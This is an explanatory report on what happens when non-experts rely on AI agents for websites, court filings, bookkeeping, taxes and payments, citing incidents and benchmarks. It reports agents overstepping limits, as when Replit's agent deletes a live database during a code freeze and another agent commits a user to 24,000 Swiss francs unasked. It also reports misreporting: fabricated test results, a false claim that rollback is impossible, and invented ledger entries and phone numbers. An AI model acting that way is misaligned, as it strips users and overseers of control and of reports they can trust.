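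Ten days later, Lovable introduced a security scan. Palmer writes that the scan only checked whether a table had any access rule, not whether the rule was right. When he tested Linkable again in May, the rules worked for logged-in visitors, but he could get around them by removing the part of the request that identified him. He could now also write to the database, and he added a record for himself marked as paid.

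An access rule can also do the opposite of what its author intended, and a scan that checks only whether a rule exists would not detect the error. TechRadar's *Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps exposing thousands of users* describes a later case in which a researcher, Taimur Khan, found that an education app denied access to logged-in users and granted it to people who were not logged in. The app exposed more than 18,000 people's records.

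Palmer and his colleague told Lovable in a formal report that the rules could be missing unless the user asked for them. An owner who knew about such rules could have asked for them in one sentence. An engineer can test the rules in minutes, and the script tested them on 1,645 sites in about a day. An attacker could therefore check every site more easily than most owners could arrange a check of one.

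INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry for the flaw, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. It also records Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. The terms of service may say this, but customers who cannot read code are the least able to protect that data.

### Moltbook

Ten months after Palmer's discovery, the same type of flaw exposed Moltbook, a far more prominent site. Moltbook was a social network where AI agents posted and commented, and it drew wide attention in the AI world in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had not written "a single line of code" and only had a vision for the technical architecture.

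Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, browsed the site like ordinary visitors. Within minutes, they found the database key in the page's code and sent a request to the database without logging in. The database returned the secret tokens that agents used to log in, which would have let anyone take over any account. It held 1.5 million of these tokens, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some containing passwords to other services. The data also showed that only about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents the site advertised.

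Wiz contacted Schlicht late in the evening of January 31. The first repair came within two hours but secured only some of the tables. Strangers could still change any public post on the site, which Wiz proved by editing one. The researchers then found another open table with 29,631 email addresses. The last repair came a little over three hours after Wiz's first message.

Although the account comes from a company that sells security, it includes the requests the researchers sent and the times of the repairs. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the misconfiguration independently.

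An engineer could have made the first discovery before the launch with a single request. Finding all the problems took an evening, which is a short time to spend on a site with 17,000 users. Schlicht could not have got the same assurance by using the site or by seeing that the first repair had worked. The owner of a less famous site may also wait much longer for someone to report the problem to her instead of exploiting it.

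### The deleted database at Replit

Data loss can happen without an attacker. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with Replit's agent. He spent about 100 hours on it and posted about his progress (TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*). Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* recounts that on the seventh day he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood.

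A day or so later, the agent deleted Lemkin's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes. Lemkin had also told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. Despite the freeze and the instruction, the agent could still run commands on the live data.

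According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, the agent also fabricated test results and data. Lemkin posted screenshots of its answers to him afterwards, in which it wrote that it had "panicked" and made a "catastrophic error in judgment". Many news stories quoted this as a confession. A language model can write such a statement whatever the cause of the failure, so the statement is poor evidence of why the deletion happened.

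The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. The Stack quotes Replit's introductory documentation, which describes a rollback as returning an app to an earlier state, "as well as any database changes". Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin eventually tried a rollback anyway and got his data back.

The user could have checked a great deal here without reading any code. He could have looked up rollback in the documentation within minutes. Before relying on it, he could have made a trial record in a test application, deleted it, and tried to restore it. He could also have downloaded a copy of the database and kept it somewhere the agent could not reach. The bicycle shop owner could test her nightly backup by deleting something unimportant and seeing whether she can restore it. Unlike the access rule, a backup has a simple test that someone who cannot read code can carry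 out and understand.

### Tools that only their maker uses

Much vibe-coded software is used only by the person who had it made. Suppose the shop owner has an agent write a program that turns her repair notes into a list of parts to order, and she runs it only on her own laptop. The program stores no customer data and strangers cannot send it requests, so a missing access rule would not matter. If the list contains the wrong brake pads, she will notice when she reads it or when the parcel arrives. A professional security review would cost her more than the program is worth.

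Spinellis argues more broadly in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* that much resistance to delegating work to AI resembles a moral panic, in which people judge a technology by its most alarming failures and discount its benefits. He recommends delegating tasks that are bounded and reversible, can be checked objectively, and have limited consequences if they fail. A prototype that helps someone explain an idea to a developer fits this description well. Only 11 percent of the web applications that Deng and colleagues collected were live, which suggests that software without a public audience is common. The others may have been experiments or abandoned projects, and the 91 percent rate applies only to the live ones.

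A private tool can very easily become public. According to Highload, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded to the RedAccess findings by saying that some users had published apps that should have stayed private, and that they could change the setting with one click. This is a fair defence of the software, but it also shows that a single setting can be the only difference between a harmless prototype and an exposed one. RedAccess's cofounder told Wired that employees start using such apps for company work without asking anyone.

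A user who cannot read code can at least check whether the whole app is public by opening its address on a phone that has never logged in, which takes a minute. If the app opens, it is public. A login page doesn't prove that the data is private, because the database may still return it to people who haven't logged in. A private app can also lose data, so the backup test is still worth doing if the notes matter to her.

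### Asking an agent to find the flaws

An owner who cannot look for flaws herself can ask an agent to do it, and the audit by Deng and colleagues suggests that this is worth doing. Agents made the initial search and found the great majority, if not all, of the flaws that the researchers later confirmed. The whole audit took about 128 hours of computing time, or less than 40 minutes per application. Newer agents also sometimes avoid a flaw without being told about it. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes a task from Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, in which the original code let anyone on the network read an error log. The agent worked out from the surrounding code that this way of serving the file skipped the login check, and it built a version that required a login. The job took 3.3 minutes and cost $1.66.

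The results still include false alarms. After removing duplicates, Deng and colleagues had about eleven possible flaws per application, of which about six were real. An owner who cannot tell which are real could ask the agent to deal with all eleven. This might break something that worked, as security instructions sometimes did in SusVibes. That is often a risk worth taking, because she can see a broken booking form and have the agent repair it, but she cannot see a missing access rule.

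She also can't see what the search missed. *DeepsecBench*, from the web hosting company Vercel, tests how well models find vulnerabilities in application code. Its score combines the share of flaws found with the share of reports that are correct. The leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 35.58 in a run that cost about $56 and took over three and a half hours. A clean report from such a search is therefore weak evidence that a site is safe.

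Deng and colleagues found that prompts asking for production-ready software and agents with built-in security measures reduced flaws the most, but neither eliminated them. An owner should probably use both, since they require little of her. If her site holds other people's addresses, she still needs an engineer to send that one request to the database without logging in.

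## What happens when people without a lawyer file what an AI drafted?

A court paper goes to an opponent who has a reason to attack it and a judge who has to rule on it, whereas an insecure website may stay online for months before anyone examines it. Opponents and judges now regularly find errors in papers that self-represented litigants (people without a lawyer, or "pro se" litigants in American courts) drafted with AI. Most of the errors that courts report are fabricated citations. Legal arguments rely on earlier decisions, and a language model can make up a convincing case name, court and date for a decision that never existed.

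### Counting fabricated citations

By November 2026, courts around the world had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI made up, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes American court records. The count comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept since 2023. When Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12, 2026, it held 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them American. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of the American decisions (59 percent) and lawyers for 587. About 20 involved only others, such as expert witnesses or judges.

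*Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) counts 11 American entries for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for 2026 up to July 27.

These figures do not show how often AI-drafted papers contain errors. Charlotin's database includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and some in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. An error enters the database only after someone notices it and a court writes about it. Courts largely depend on the parties to catch errors, so a fake case can go unnoticed if the opponent doesn't look it up. Some of the growth is probably due to opponents and judges learning to check.

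The database also covers very few of the cases people file. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) counted 41,490 new federal civil cases with a self-represented party in fiscal year 2025, excluding prisoners' cases. For 2025, Langham counted 308 entries for self-represented litigants in state and federal courts together. The database cannot show whether most of these litigants filed nothing false or most false citations went unnoticed.

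Courts rarely determine which AI tool a litigant used. Most of these filings probably came from chatbots rather than agents, so the litigant had a chance to check the draft before submitting it.

### The cost of each legal check

Suppose a pipe bursts above the bicycle shop and ruins the stock. The owner sues her landlord, and an AI drafts the complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit), which cites six earlier cases. The table lists what she would need to check, from quickest to slowest. It adapts a list by Hicks and adds rough time estimates.

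| Question | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|
| Does the cited case exist? | A few minutes and a free lookup |
| Does the case support the claim? | About an hour of careful reading |
| Is the case still good law? | A citator, usually part of a paid research service |
| Is this the right argument, and is it in time? | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

She can do the first check herself. The Free Law Project's CourtListener has a free tool, Citation Lookup, that takes a citation and opens the case if it can find it. If she pastes in a whole page, the tool looks up only the first citation, so she could see one real case and wrongly conclude that all six exist. A separate service for programmers checks every citation in a document against a database of more than 18 million citations.

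She has to read the decision to find out whether a case supports her argument, because the lookup does not show this. A lay reader can get this wrong, since judges often set out one side's argument at length before rejecting it, and she might mistake the rejected argument for the ruling.

Even if her complaint describes a case accurately, she may not be able to rely on it, because a higher court may have overturned it. Lawyers check this with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. The good ones require a paid subscription. The Free Law Project is building a free one and testing it on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped label.

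The last question is the hardest. Suppose a woman files a complaint that relies on a law giving people six years to sue over a broken contract. The court treats her claim as one for damaged property, which has a limit of three years, and she filed in the fourth. She loses, even though every citation in her complaint is real, accurate and current. She would have needed a lawyer to tell her that the complaint used the wrong time limit.

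Current models make damaging mistakes of this sort. Hicks describes a test that Harvey, a legal AI company, ran on AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The cases in these briefs were real, and in part of the test the models could search CourtListener.

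Such mistakes are almost absent from Charlotin's database. In the copy from the end of May 2026, the 30 newest entries for self-represented litigants all date from that month. In 26 of them, the litigant had submitted something fabricated, usually a case. Three others involved only false quotations or misdescribed cases, and one listed no details. None mentions a missed deadline or a needless concession, partly because the database is designed to track hallucinations. A court that rejects a claim for being late also has no reason to ask who drafted it, so nobody else is likely to have counted these errors.

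Removing fake cases from a filing does not fix the argument they supported. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers deleted the fabricated citations but left the statements of law in place. According to Vaquill, the court found that this did not correct the filing and called it a coverup.

Fabricated citations may soon become less common, because an AI assistant connected to CourtListener can look up real cases while it drafts. Litigants would benefit, but they would also lose a useful warning. An outsider can spot a fake case in minutes and then knows not to trust the rest of the draft. Checking citations would not alert her to a problem in a complaint that cites six real cases but uses the wrong time limit.

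Using an AI can also hurt a litigant in a way that checking the finished document would not reveal, because opponents have begun to demand people's prompts and the AI's replies as evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) describes two federal rulings from February 2026. A judge in Michigan protected a self-represented plaintiff's ChatGPT records, but a judge in New York refused to protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude, because the chatbot was not a lawyer and his lawyer had not told him to use it. If the shop owner tells a chatbot that she knew about the leaking pipe for months, the landlord's lawyer may read it.

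### The case of Oscar Brownfield

Oscar Brownfield was a substitute teacher and wrestling coach for a school district in Cherokee County, Oklahoma. He says the district illegally removed him after he complained about discrimination against female athletes. He sued in federal court without a lawyer.

When the district asked the court to decide the case without a trial, Brownfield responded with a motion for sanctions, written with AI. The motion accused the district's lawyers of knowingly filing false claims and asked the court to strike parts of their papers.

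The lawyers looked up Brownfield's citations and reported problems with eight cases. Some did not exist, and others lacked the words he quoted, did not support his point or had come out the other way. Brownfield did not dispute the findings and admitted that he had not checked the citations. The court's order of March 19, 2026, which Berman (2026) quotes at length in *Well-Reasoned "Hallucination" Analysis*, groups these faults together, so it is unclear how many of the eight a free lookup would have caught.

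Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who signs a court paper to first make a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. The court read the litigant's papers generously because he had no lawyer, but it held him to this rule and found that he had not made that inquiry.

The district's lawyers wanted $7,000 for the time they had spent on the motion. The court ordered Brownfield to pay $500, about two hours of one lawyer's time. It gave him credit for his candour, for promising not to use generative AI in that court again, and for completing a two-month course on AI errors and ethics before the hearing. The course had cost him $1,800, bringing his total to at least $2,300.

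His motion failed too. He then argued that the fine ignored the leniency courts owe to people without lawyers, but in April the court refused to cancel it. Because of the fabricated cases, his attack on his opponents had led to a finding against him, but his lawsuit continued, and he was then preparing for trial on his original claim.

### Duties and sanctions

The best-known case of this kind, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), involved lawyers. Two New York lawyers with limited access to a research service used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's request to dismiss their client's injury claim. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the judge questioned these decisions, the lawyers filed supposed copies of them, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared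 on the fake opinions. He found bad faith mainly in how the lawyers behaved after the decisions were questioned.

Eight days earlier, according to Charlotin's database, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint that relied on two fabricated cases and ordered the litigant to pay the opponent's legal costs.

Rule 11 binds both lawyers and people representing themselves, but lawyers have more to lose because only they must also answer to professional rules. Among the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 and a monetary amount in 158, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

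Courts are usually gentler with people who have no lawyer. For 22 of the 30 entries from May 2026, the database listed a warning, an admonishment or no sanction. Only three litigants had to pay anything: $1,000, $100 and 100 Canadian dollars. New York's state judges are also not imposing large fines on non-lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). In *Sheerer v. Panas*, a California appeals court held that self-represented litigants must follow the same rule on fake citations as lawyers, but it sanctioned nobody (California Attorney's Fees' *Sanctions*).

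Courts often lose this patience at the second offence. In August 2025, a federal court in Michigan warned Paul Kimmel to verify his citations. By November, he had filed papers with dozens more fake or misrepresented cases, and the court made him pay $2,900 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant*, 2025). Another court had overlooked at least 17 false cases, quotations and statements in a plaintiff's earlier brief. When the next motion contained 13 more, the court struck it and the accompanying replies (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). An inability to check doesn't fully explain these repeat offences, since anyone can look up whether a case exists.

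Costs can rise much further when a court makes the litigant pay the opponent's lawyers. A federal judge in Florida ordered two self-represented plaintiffs to pay $11,740 in fees and asked why they should not pay another $20,000 or more, after they filed papers with over 50 apparent AI errors (Mealey's, *Judge Ponders Sanctions After Plaintiffs Rely On 50 Cite, Quote Errors* (2026)). In August 2026, a California appeals court ordered a husband and wife to pay their opponent's legal fees for the whole appeal (California Courts Newsroom, *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026)).

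Even a small fine can put the case at risk. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes an order in which a court fined a mother and son $600 in total, or $200 for each of three misrepresented citations, with each of them owing $300. The court warned that it might dismiss their claims if they did not pay.

The share of American entries with a monetary sanction fell from 18.5 percent in 2025 to 8.7 percent in the first seven months of 2026, although Langham sees an ongoing crackdown in the same figures. The final 2026 share will be higher because some litigants and lawyers were still waiting to hear their penalty, but most people whom a court catches do not pay a fine.

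### More lawsuits

People without lawyers are filing many more federal lawsuits. Shah and Levy found an average of 23,210 such cases a year from 2005 to 2022, then 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. Their share of all federal civil cases had long been stable at around 11 percent but rose to 16.8 percent. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 such cases in 2026 as of May.

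Almost all of the increase comes from plaintiffs, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. The rise is concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work. It is essentially absent in patent and securities cases, which require expertise long after the complaint is filed. One would expect this pattern if AI made drafting easier.

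Shah and Levy also found direct evidence of AI use by running an AI-text detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints. It flagged one complaint in the half filed before the release of ChatGPT. The share it flagged rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in early 2026.

This evidence does not prove that AI caused the increase, and Shah and Levy do not claim that it does. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points to rising consumer debt and defaults, which also bring people to court. He notes that self-represented federal filings grew by nearly 13 percent between 2007 and 2013, around the last great recession (MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*). The 2025 figure is 79 percent above the earlier average. Economic trouble may well have contributed, but it would need a much larger effect than it had then to explain the whole increase.

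### Results in court

Before AI, self-represented plaintiffs lost 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) offers the most direct evidence on whether AI has changed this. It examines 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights cases and a group of other statutory cases. Nobody recorded which plaintiffs had used AI, so the paper scores each complaint on three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary and words that language models favour. It then compares high-scoring complaints with the rest, excluding any on standard court forms.

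The high-scoring complaints looked more like a lawyer's work, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in the others. But courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others, and more of them ended before the defendant answered (47.8 versus 39.0 percent). A larger share also came from first-time filers.

There is too little data to say much about winning, because few cases reached a judgment clearly for one side. The plaintiffs with high-scoring complaints won three of 47, and the others won 28 of 333, a difference that could easily be chance.

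The higher dismissal rate does not show that AI hurt anyone's case, because some of these plaintiffs may have had weak claims that they would never have written up without help. AI may also have turned some sound claims into bad complaints. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing similar claims drafted with and without AI, which this study could not do. Many recent cases are also still open, and the scoring is imperfect, since some complaints from before ChatGPT score high.

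A win in this study means a judgment for the plaintiff, so settlements don't count. Lawyers for employers told Bloomberg Law that self-represented litigants now use AI to file large volumes of papers and complex requests for documents, and that this leads to longer cases and higher settlements. These lawyers have an interest in complaining, but if they are right, AI may be helping some plaintiffs get money that the study doesn't count as a win.

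Cohen-Sasson also points out that if the win rate stays the same while more people file, more people win. More people also lose, and some of them have to pay the other side's costs.

Both studies cover only federal courts, but state and local courts handle over 90 percent of civil litigation in the United States. Shah and Levy expect a larger increase there because filing is cheaper and the rules are simpler. This is plausible, but they cannot test it with federal data.

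### The work for courts and opponents

Federal courts are closing self-represented cases at the same speed as before, but each case now has more docket entries, which record its motions, responses and orders. Shah and Levy found that by the second quarter of 2025, the average self-represented case had 23.3 entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. The number of cases also grew, so the total number of entries per court had risen by 158 percent.

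A single household can file a lot of AI-drafted papers. In November 2025, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of North Carolina (2025) ordered two debtors to explain a series of papers they had filed within three weeks, apparently with the help of AI. The papers included a motion to undo a judgment and a motion for sanctions.

Some of the effects are good for judges. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, told a conference that she had seen better pleadings and more informed responses from people without lawyers. But she also recalled a brief that "seemed to make a lot of sense" at first but cited cases that did not exist.

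If the person who files a document doesn't look up its citations, the opponent or the court has to. Brownfield's opponents recovered $500 of the $7,000 they asked for. Sometimes the opponent and the court miss the error too. In *H. C. v. Contreras*, which Charlotin lists under both a lawyer and a judge, a California appeals court reversed the judgment in May 2026.

A party who fails to check the other side's citations can lose the right to object to them. In *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a man wanted to share the couple's dog after a divorce, and his ex-wife's lawyer cited two cases that did not exist. The ex-husband's lawyer did not notice and gave the trial court a draft order that cited them. The appeals court held that the ex-husband had therefore forfeited his right to challenge the decision, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited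 Hallucinated Cases* (2026). A person without a lawyer could presumably lose an objection in the same way, and so should look up the other side's cases as well as their own.

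## What happens when an agent keeps the books, files the taxes or moves the money?

The landlord's lawyer has a reason to look up every case the shop owner cites, but nobody has a similar reason to check her bookkeeping. How long a financial error stays hidden depends on the task. If an agent pays the wrong person, she can see it in her bank account the same day, though she may not get the money back. If it records a purchase under the wrong heading, she may find out when an accountant prepares the year-end figures, or not at all. A mistake on a tax return can surface years later, when the tax authority asks for receipts, and she may never recognize a poor investment as a mistake.

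### Payments

Noticing a wrong payment quickly helps only if someone can reverse it. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the developer pashpashpash describes giving an agent a cryptocurrency wallet holding $50,000, a Twitter account and permission to trade. A stranger created a token in the agent's name and put 5 percent of the supply, about 52 million tokens, into its wallet. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sent it to people who begged for money online.

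Then the agent's session crashed. The owner started a new one and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It resumed the routine but did not learn that the wallet already held 52 million tokens. When someone asked for about $320 for an uncle's medical treatment, the agent bought roughly that amount in tokens, checked the balance, mistook all of it for the new purchase and sent everything. At the market price, the tokens were worth about $450,000.

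The owner is the only source for this account, and the loss was partly on paper, since selling 5 percent of a days-old token would have pushed its price down. The publicity also brought in trading fees, and he writes that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day. But comparing the balance before and after the purchase, which takes no expertise, would have exposed the error. He knew that a new session loses what the agent learned in the old one but overlooked the risk, which a less technical owner would not have known about.

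An agent can also commit its user to a payment without making one. Știrile ProTV's *IA merge la cumpărături în locul nostru*, a Romanian news report, relays a New York Times story about an American entrepreneur who asked an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, which he had not authorised.

Users may not get their money back when an agent makes a wrong purchase or transfer. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares an agent to a friend who borrows your credit card and buys the wrong thing, since the bank considers the purchase authorised. American law limits what consumers lose through unauthorised transfers, but CBA, a trade group for American banks, warns that this limit may not apply when a customer has given her payment details to an agent. CBA's members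 would bear more of the losses if the limit did apply, so a court might disagree with the group's reading. TechRadar's *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* reports that the bank has asked customers not to give agents their usernames and passwords.

In March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority confirmed that existing consumer law applies to purchases made through agents (The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*). That month, the Financial Conduct Authority said it would consider whether payments made by agents need new rules. Payment Expert (2026) noted that questions of consent and liability were still unresolved.

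Under the FCA's guidance of November 24, financial firms should consider what liabilities they take on by accepting an agent's instructions, and whether to accept payments from agents at all, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. They should also give consumers clear disclaimers about the limits of AI-generated financial information. A disclaimer may warn the shop owner, but it does not help her tell whether a particular payment is right.

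A user can limit the damage without judging the agent's work. Kiplinger recommends a separate account with a small balance, and ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* advises requiring approval before every purchase. If the agent can reach only an account with $500 in it and no overdraft, it cannot spend more than $500.

### Books that balance and are still wrong

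Bookkeeping's built-in checks catch many omissions and typing errors, but they cannot show what the money was spent on. In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction appears in at least two accounts. If the shop buys brake pads for $90, the bank account falls by $90 and the parts expense account rises by $90, so the two sides always agree. At the end of the month, a bookkeeper also reconciles the ledger with the bank by comparing the two balances and tracing any difference to its cause. The books would pass both checks even if the $90 had been spent on something other than brake pads.

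Suppose a shop owner moves $1,200 from the shop's account to her own in March to pay for a holiday. Her agent books payments from receipts, so it misses the transfer. At the end of the year, the ledger shows $9,400 in the bank and the bank statement shows $8,200. She asks the agent to make them match. It finds a $1,200 transfer on the statement that has no receipt and enters it as "workshop tools, $1,200". The ledger's bank balance falls to $8,200, which matches the statement, and the recorded cost of tools rises by $1,200.

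Money that an owner takes out for herself is not a business expense. Her profit for the year was $40,000, but the books show $38,800, and the agent copies this figure to her tax return. If she owes 30 percent on each additional dollar of profit, she pays $360 too little. The return's arithmetic is correct, so tax software would find no error. Two years later, the tax authority asks for the receipt. She has to pay the $360, probably with interest and perhaps a penalty, and explain why her books list tools she never bought.

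The difference between the two balances was a warning, and the invented entry removed it. If a supplier had charged her twice, the same entry could have hidden the mistake and cost her the refund. She could have caught the invented entry without knowing accounting, because she knows she didn't buy $1,200 worth of tools. But she would have had to read through the year's entries, which is the kind of work she wanted the agent to do for her.

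Agents sometimes make up information they don't have. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to submit an app to Apple's App Store. The form required a phone number, and the agent made one up, although it had earlier asked its users for login details. Apple accepted the app, and the researchers found the invented number only in the logs.

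Pressure to make the totals agree may also make a model less likely to report a problem. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 710 bundles of synthetic invoices, bank statements and contracts. The models had to write the ledger entries, cite the documents behind each one and draw up a balance sheet. In 230 bundles, the documents contradicted each other, and the models were supposed to say so instead of producing a balance sheet. On the other bundles, no model got more than 46 percent of the balance sheets exactly right.

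In a smaller trial, software showed the models how far their balance sheets differed from their own entries and let them try again. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but the smaller models' rate of detecting contradictions fell by 13 to 52 points. The experiment did not test whether the models invented entries, and stronger models have appeared since.

### Tests on bookkeeping

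In the summer of 2025, the New York company Penrose published AccountingBench, which tested whether models could keep a real software company's books for a year. The accounting firm GMA CPA notes in its summary that small errors in this work can compound. If the agent misses a payment in January, February starts with the wrong balance, and a made-up correction in February gives March a false starting point too.

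*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test that covers more companies. Forty-two accounting experts wrote 160 month-end tasks for ten fictional companies, and nine models each tried every task eight times. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 percent of the grading criteria on average. No model got more than 2.6 percent of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts. For 58 percent of the tasks, no model got everything right in any attempt.

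The benchmark keeps tasks on which earlier models did badly, so these scores don't measure how often an agent would get a bicycle shop's books wrong. Ramp, which helped build the benchmark, also has its own accounting agent. The individual errors are more informative than the scores.

In one practice task, a law firm paid some costs for its clients and recovered them later. It had booked $23,500 in fees for outside lawyers as an ordinary expense, when it should have recorded them as money to be recovered. The agent compared two records of recoverable costs, found that both showed zero, and concluded that no dollar amounts in the books needed correcting. Both records showed zero because the $23,500 was in a different account. The agent had not opened the document that allowed the firm to recover the fees.

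Benchek and colleagues also had a language model classify 74 poor attempts by the three best models. Most failed because of reasoning errors, such as treating a program director's report as a donor's written permission to release $15,000 in restricted funds, and none failed because of trouble using the software. The benchmark left out tasks that require asking a person for information. In the shop owner's case, one question about the $1,200 would have prevented the error.

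Better agents may make fewer visible errors without making fewer errors of judgment. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) had agents build financial spreadsheets and found that on harder tasks the calculations were more often wrong, but the workbooks still looked complete and well structured. Misreadings and poor professional judgment caused 85 percent of the faulty attempts in the strongest group, the Claude and GPT agents, compared with 52 percent in the weaker group. The stronger agents made far fewer errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet, but not fewer errors of misreading and judgment. A user might notice a file that doesn't work, but would need some knowledge of the business and of finance to notice a poor assumption about next year's sales.

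### Tax returns

Early tests of AI on taxes measured calculation alone. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave models all the facts for 51 fairly simple American returns. The best model got 81.22 percent of the lines right but only 32.35 percent of the returns, because an error on one line can cause errors on the lines that depend on it. Some errors were tiny. On one return, a model used the tax rates to calculate $2,789 in tax, but the instructions require the official table, which gives $2,792. Bock and colleagues work for Column Tax, a tax software company, but other researchers later found similar results.

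*Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on returns for tax year 2025. GPT-6 got 38 percent of the returns completely right without web search and 66 percent with it. Claude Opus 5.5 got 40 and 64 percent. The paper then had models write tax programs from the official forms and correct them line by line against example returns from an existing free program. GPT-6's program got every return in the final test right, and Claude Opus 5.5's got 85 percent right. Ordinary tax software is therefore safer for the calculation than an agent that works out each return itself.

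Even perfect software would calculate the shop owner's tax from a profit of $38,800. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a Columbia University benchmark whose paper is still under review, tests whether agents find missing facts. It withholds some facts that the agent can get only by asking a simulated taxpayer, who answers exactly what the agent asks.

On the benchmark's 55 tax cases, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of getting every important field right, at 64.0 percent, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest rate of getting the final result right, at 81.8 percent. Fable got every important field right in at most 64.0 percent of cases, so at least 17.8 percent of its returns had the right final result but an error in an important field. Someone who compared only the final figure with an accountant's would miss those errors. The simulated taxpayer can also supply the missing facts, whereas a real shop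 owner may have forgotten what a transfer in March was for.

On company taxes, too, agents score higher on calculating than on applying the rules. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), the highest score on calculation was 87.97 percent, but no model scored above 74 percent on preparing forms and filings.

The tax authority can accept a return that is wrong. Bock and colleagues note that the American tax authority has no tax calculation software of its own and does not know the correct answer in advance. The shop owner could receive her refund on time and take it as proof that the agent did the work correctly, although nobody had looked at the tools.

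### Investments

Investment results come in regularly but are weak evidence of whether a decision was good. Suppose an agent chooses a portfolio that will earn on average two percentage points a year less than a low-cost index fund, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of about ten points. After one year, there is a 42 percent chance that the agent's portfolio is ahead. After ten years, the chance is still about 26 percent. The owner could therefore be satisfied for ten years with a portfolio that a competent adviser would have questioned at the start.

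### The missing second person

Many businesses separate duties so that they don't rely on managers alone to notice every false entry. One person approves a payment, another records it, and someone else reconciles the ledger with the bank. An outside auditor compares a sample of entries with the documents behind them. In the case of the $1,200, a second person could have asked to see the receipt for the tools.

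Barings Bank lacked this separation. Nick Leeson controlled both his trading and the office that processed the trades, so he could hide his losses until they brought down the bank in 1995. Spinellis recounts that the inquiry blamed managers, rather than delegation itself, because they had not understood the business, separated the duties or acted on warnings.

Leeson hid his losses deliberately, while an agent that guesses at a missing receipt may not be hiding anything. But like Leeson, an agent that pays the shop's bills, records the payments and reconciles the account controls both the money and the records. A sole trader or a household has no colleague to take over one of these jobs, and usually no auditor. An agent cannot yet replace the auditor. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) found that agents complete audit documents much faster than auditors, but that the results are not usable without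 professional review.

The owner can restore some of the separation by giving the agent read-only access to the bank account and making the payments herself. She can also tell it to list every payment without a receipt under "unexplained". If it follows the instruction, she will find $1,200 there at the end of the year and may remember the holiday. She would still need an accountant to catch entries that have a receipt but are in the wrong category.

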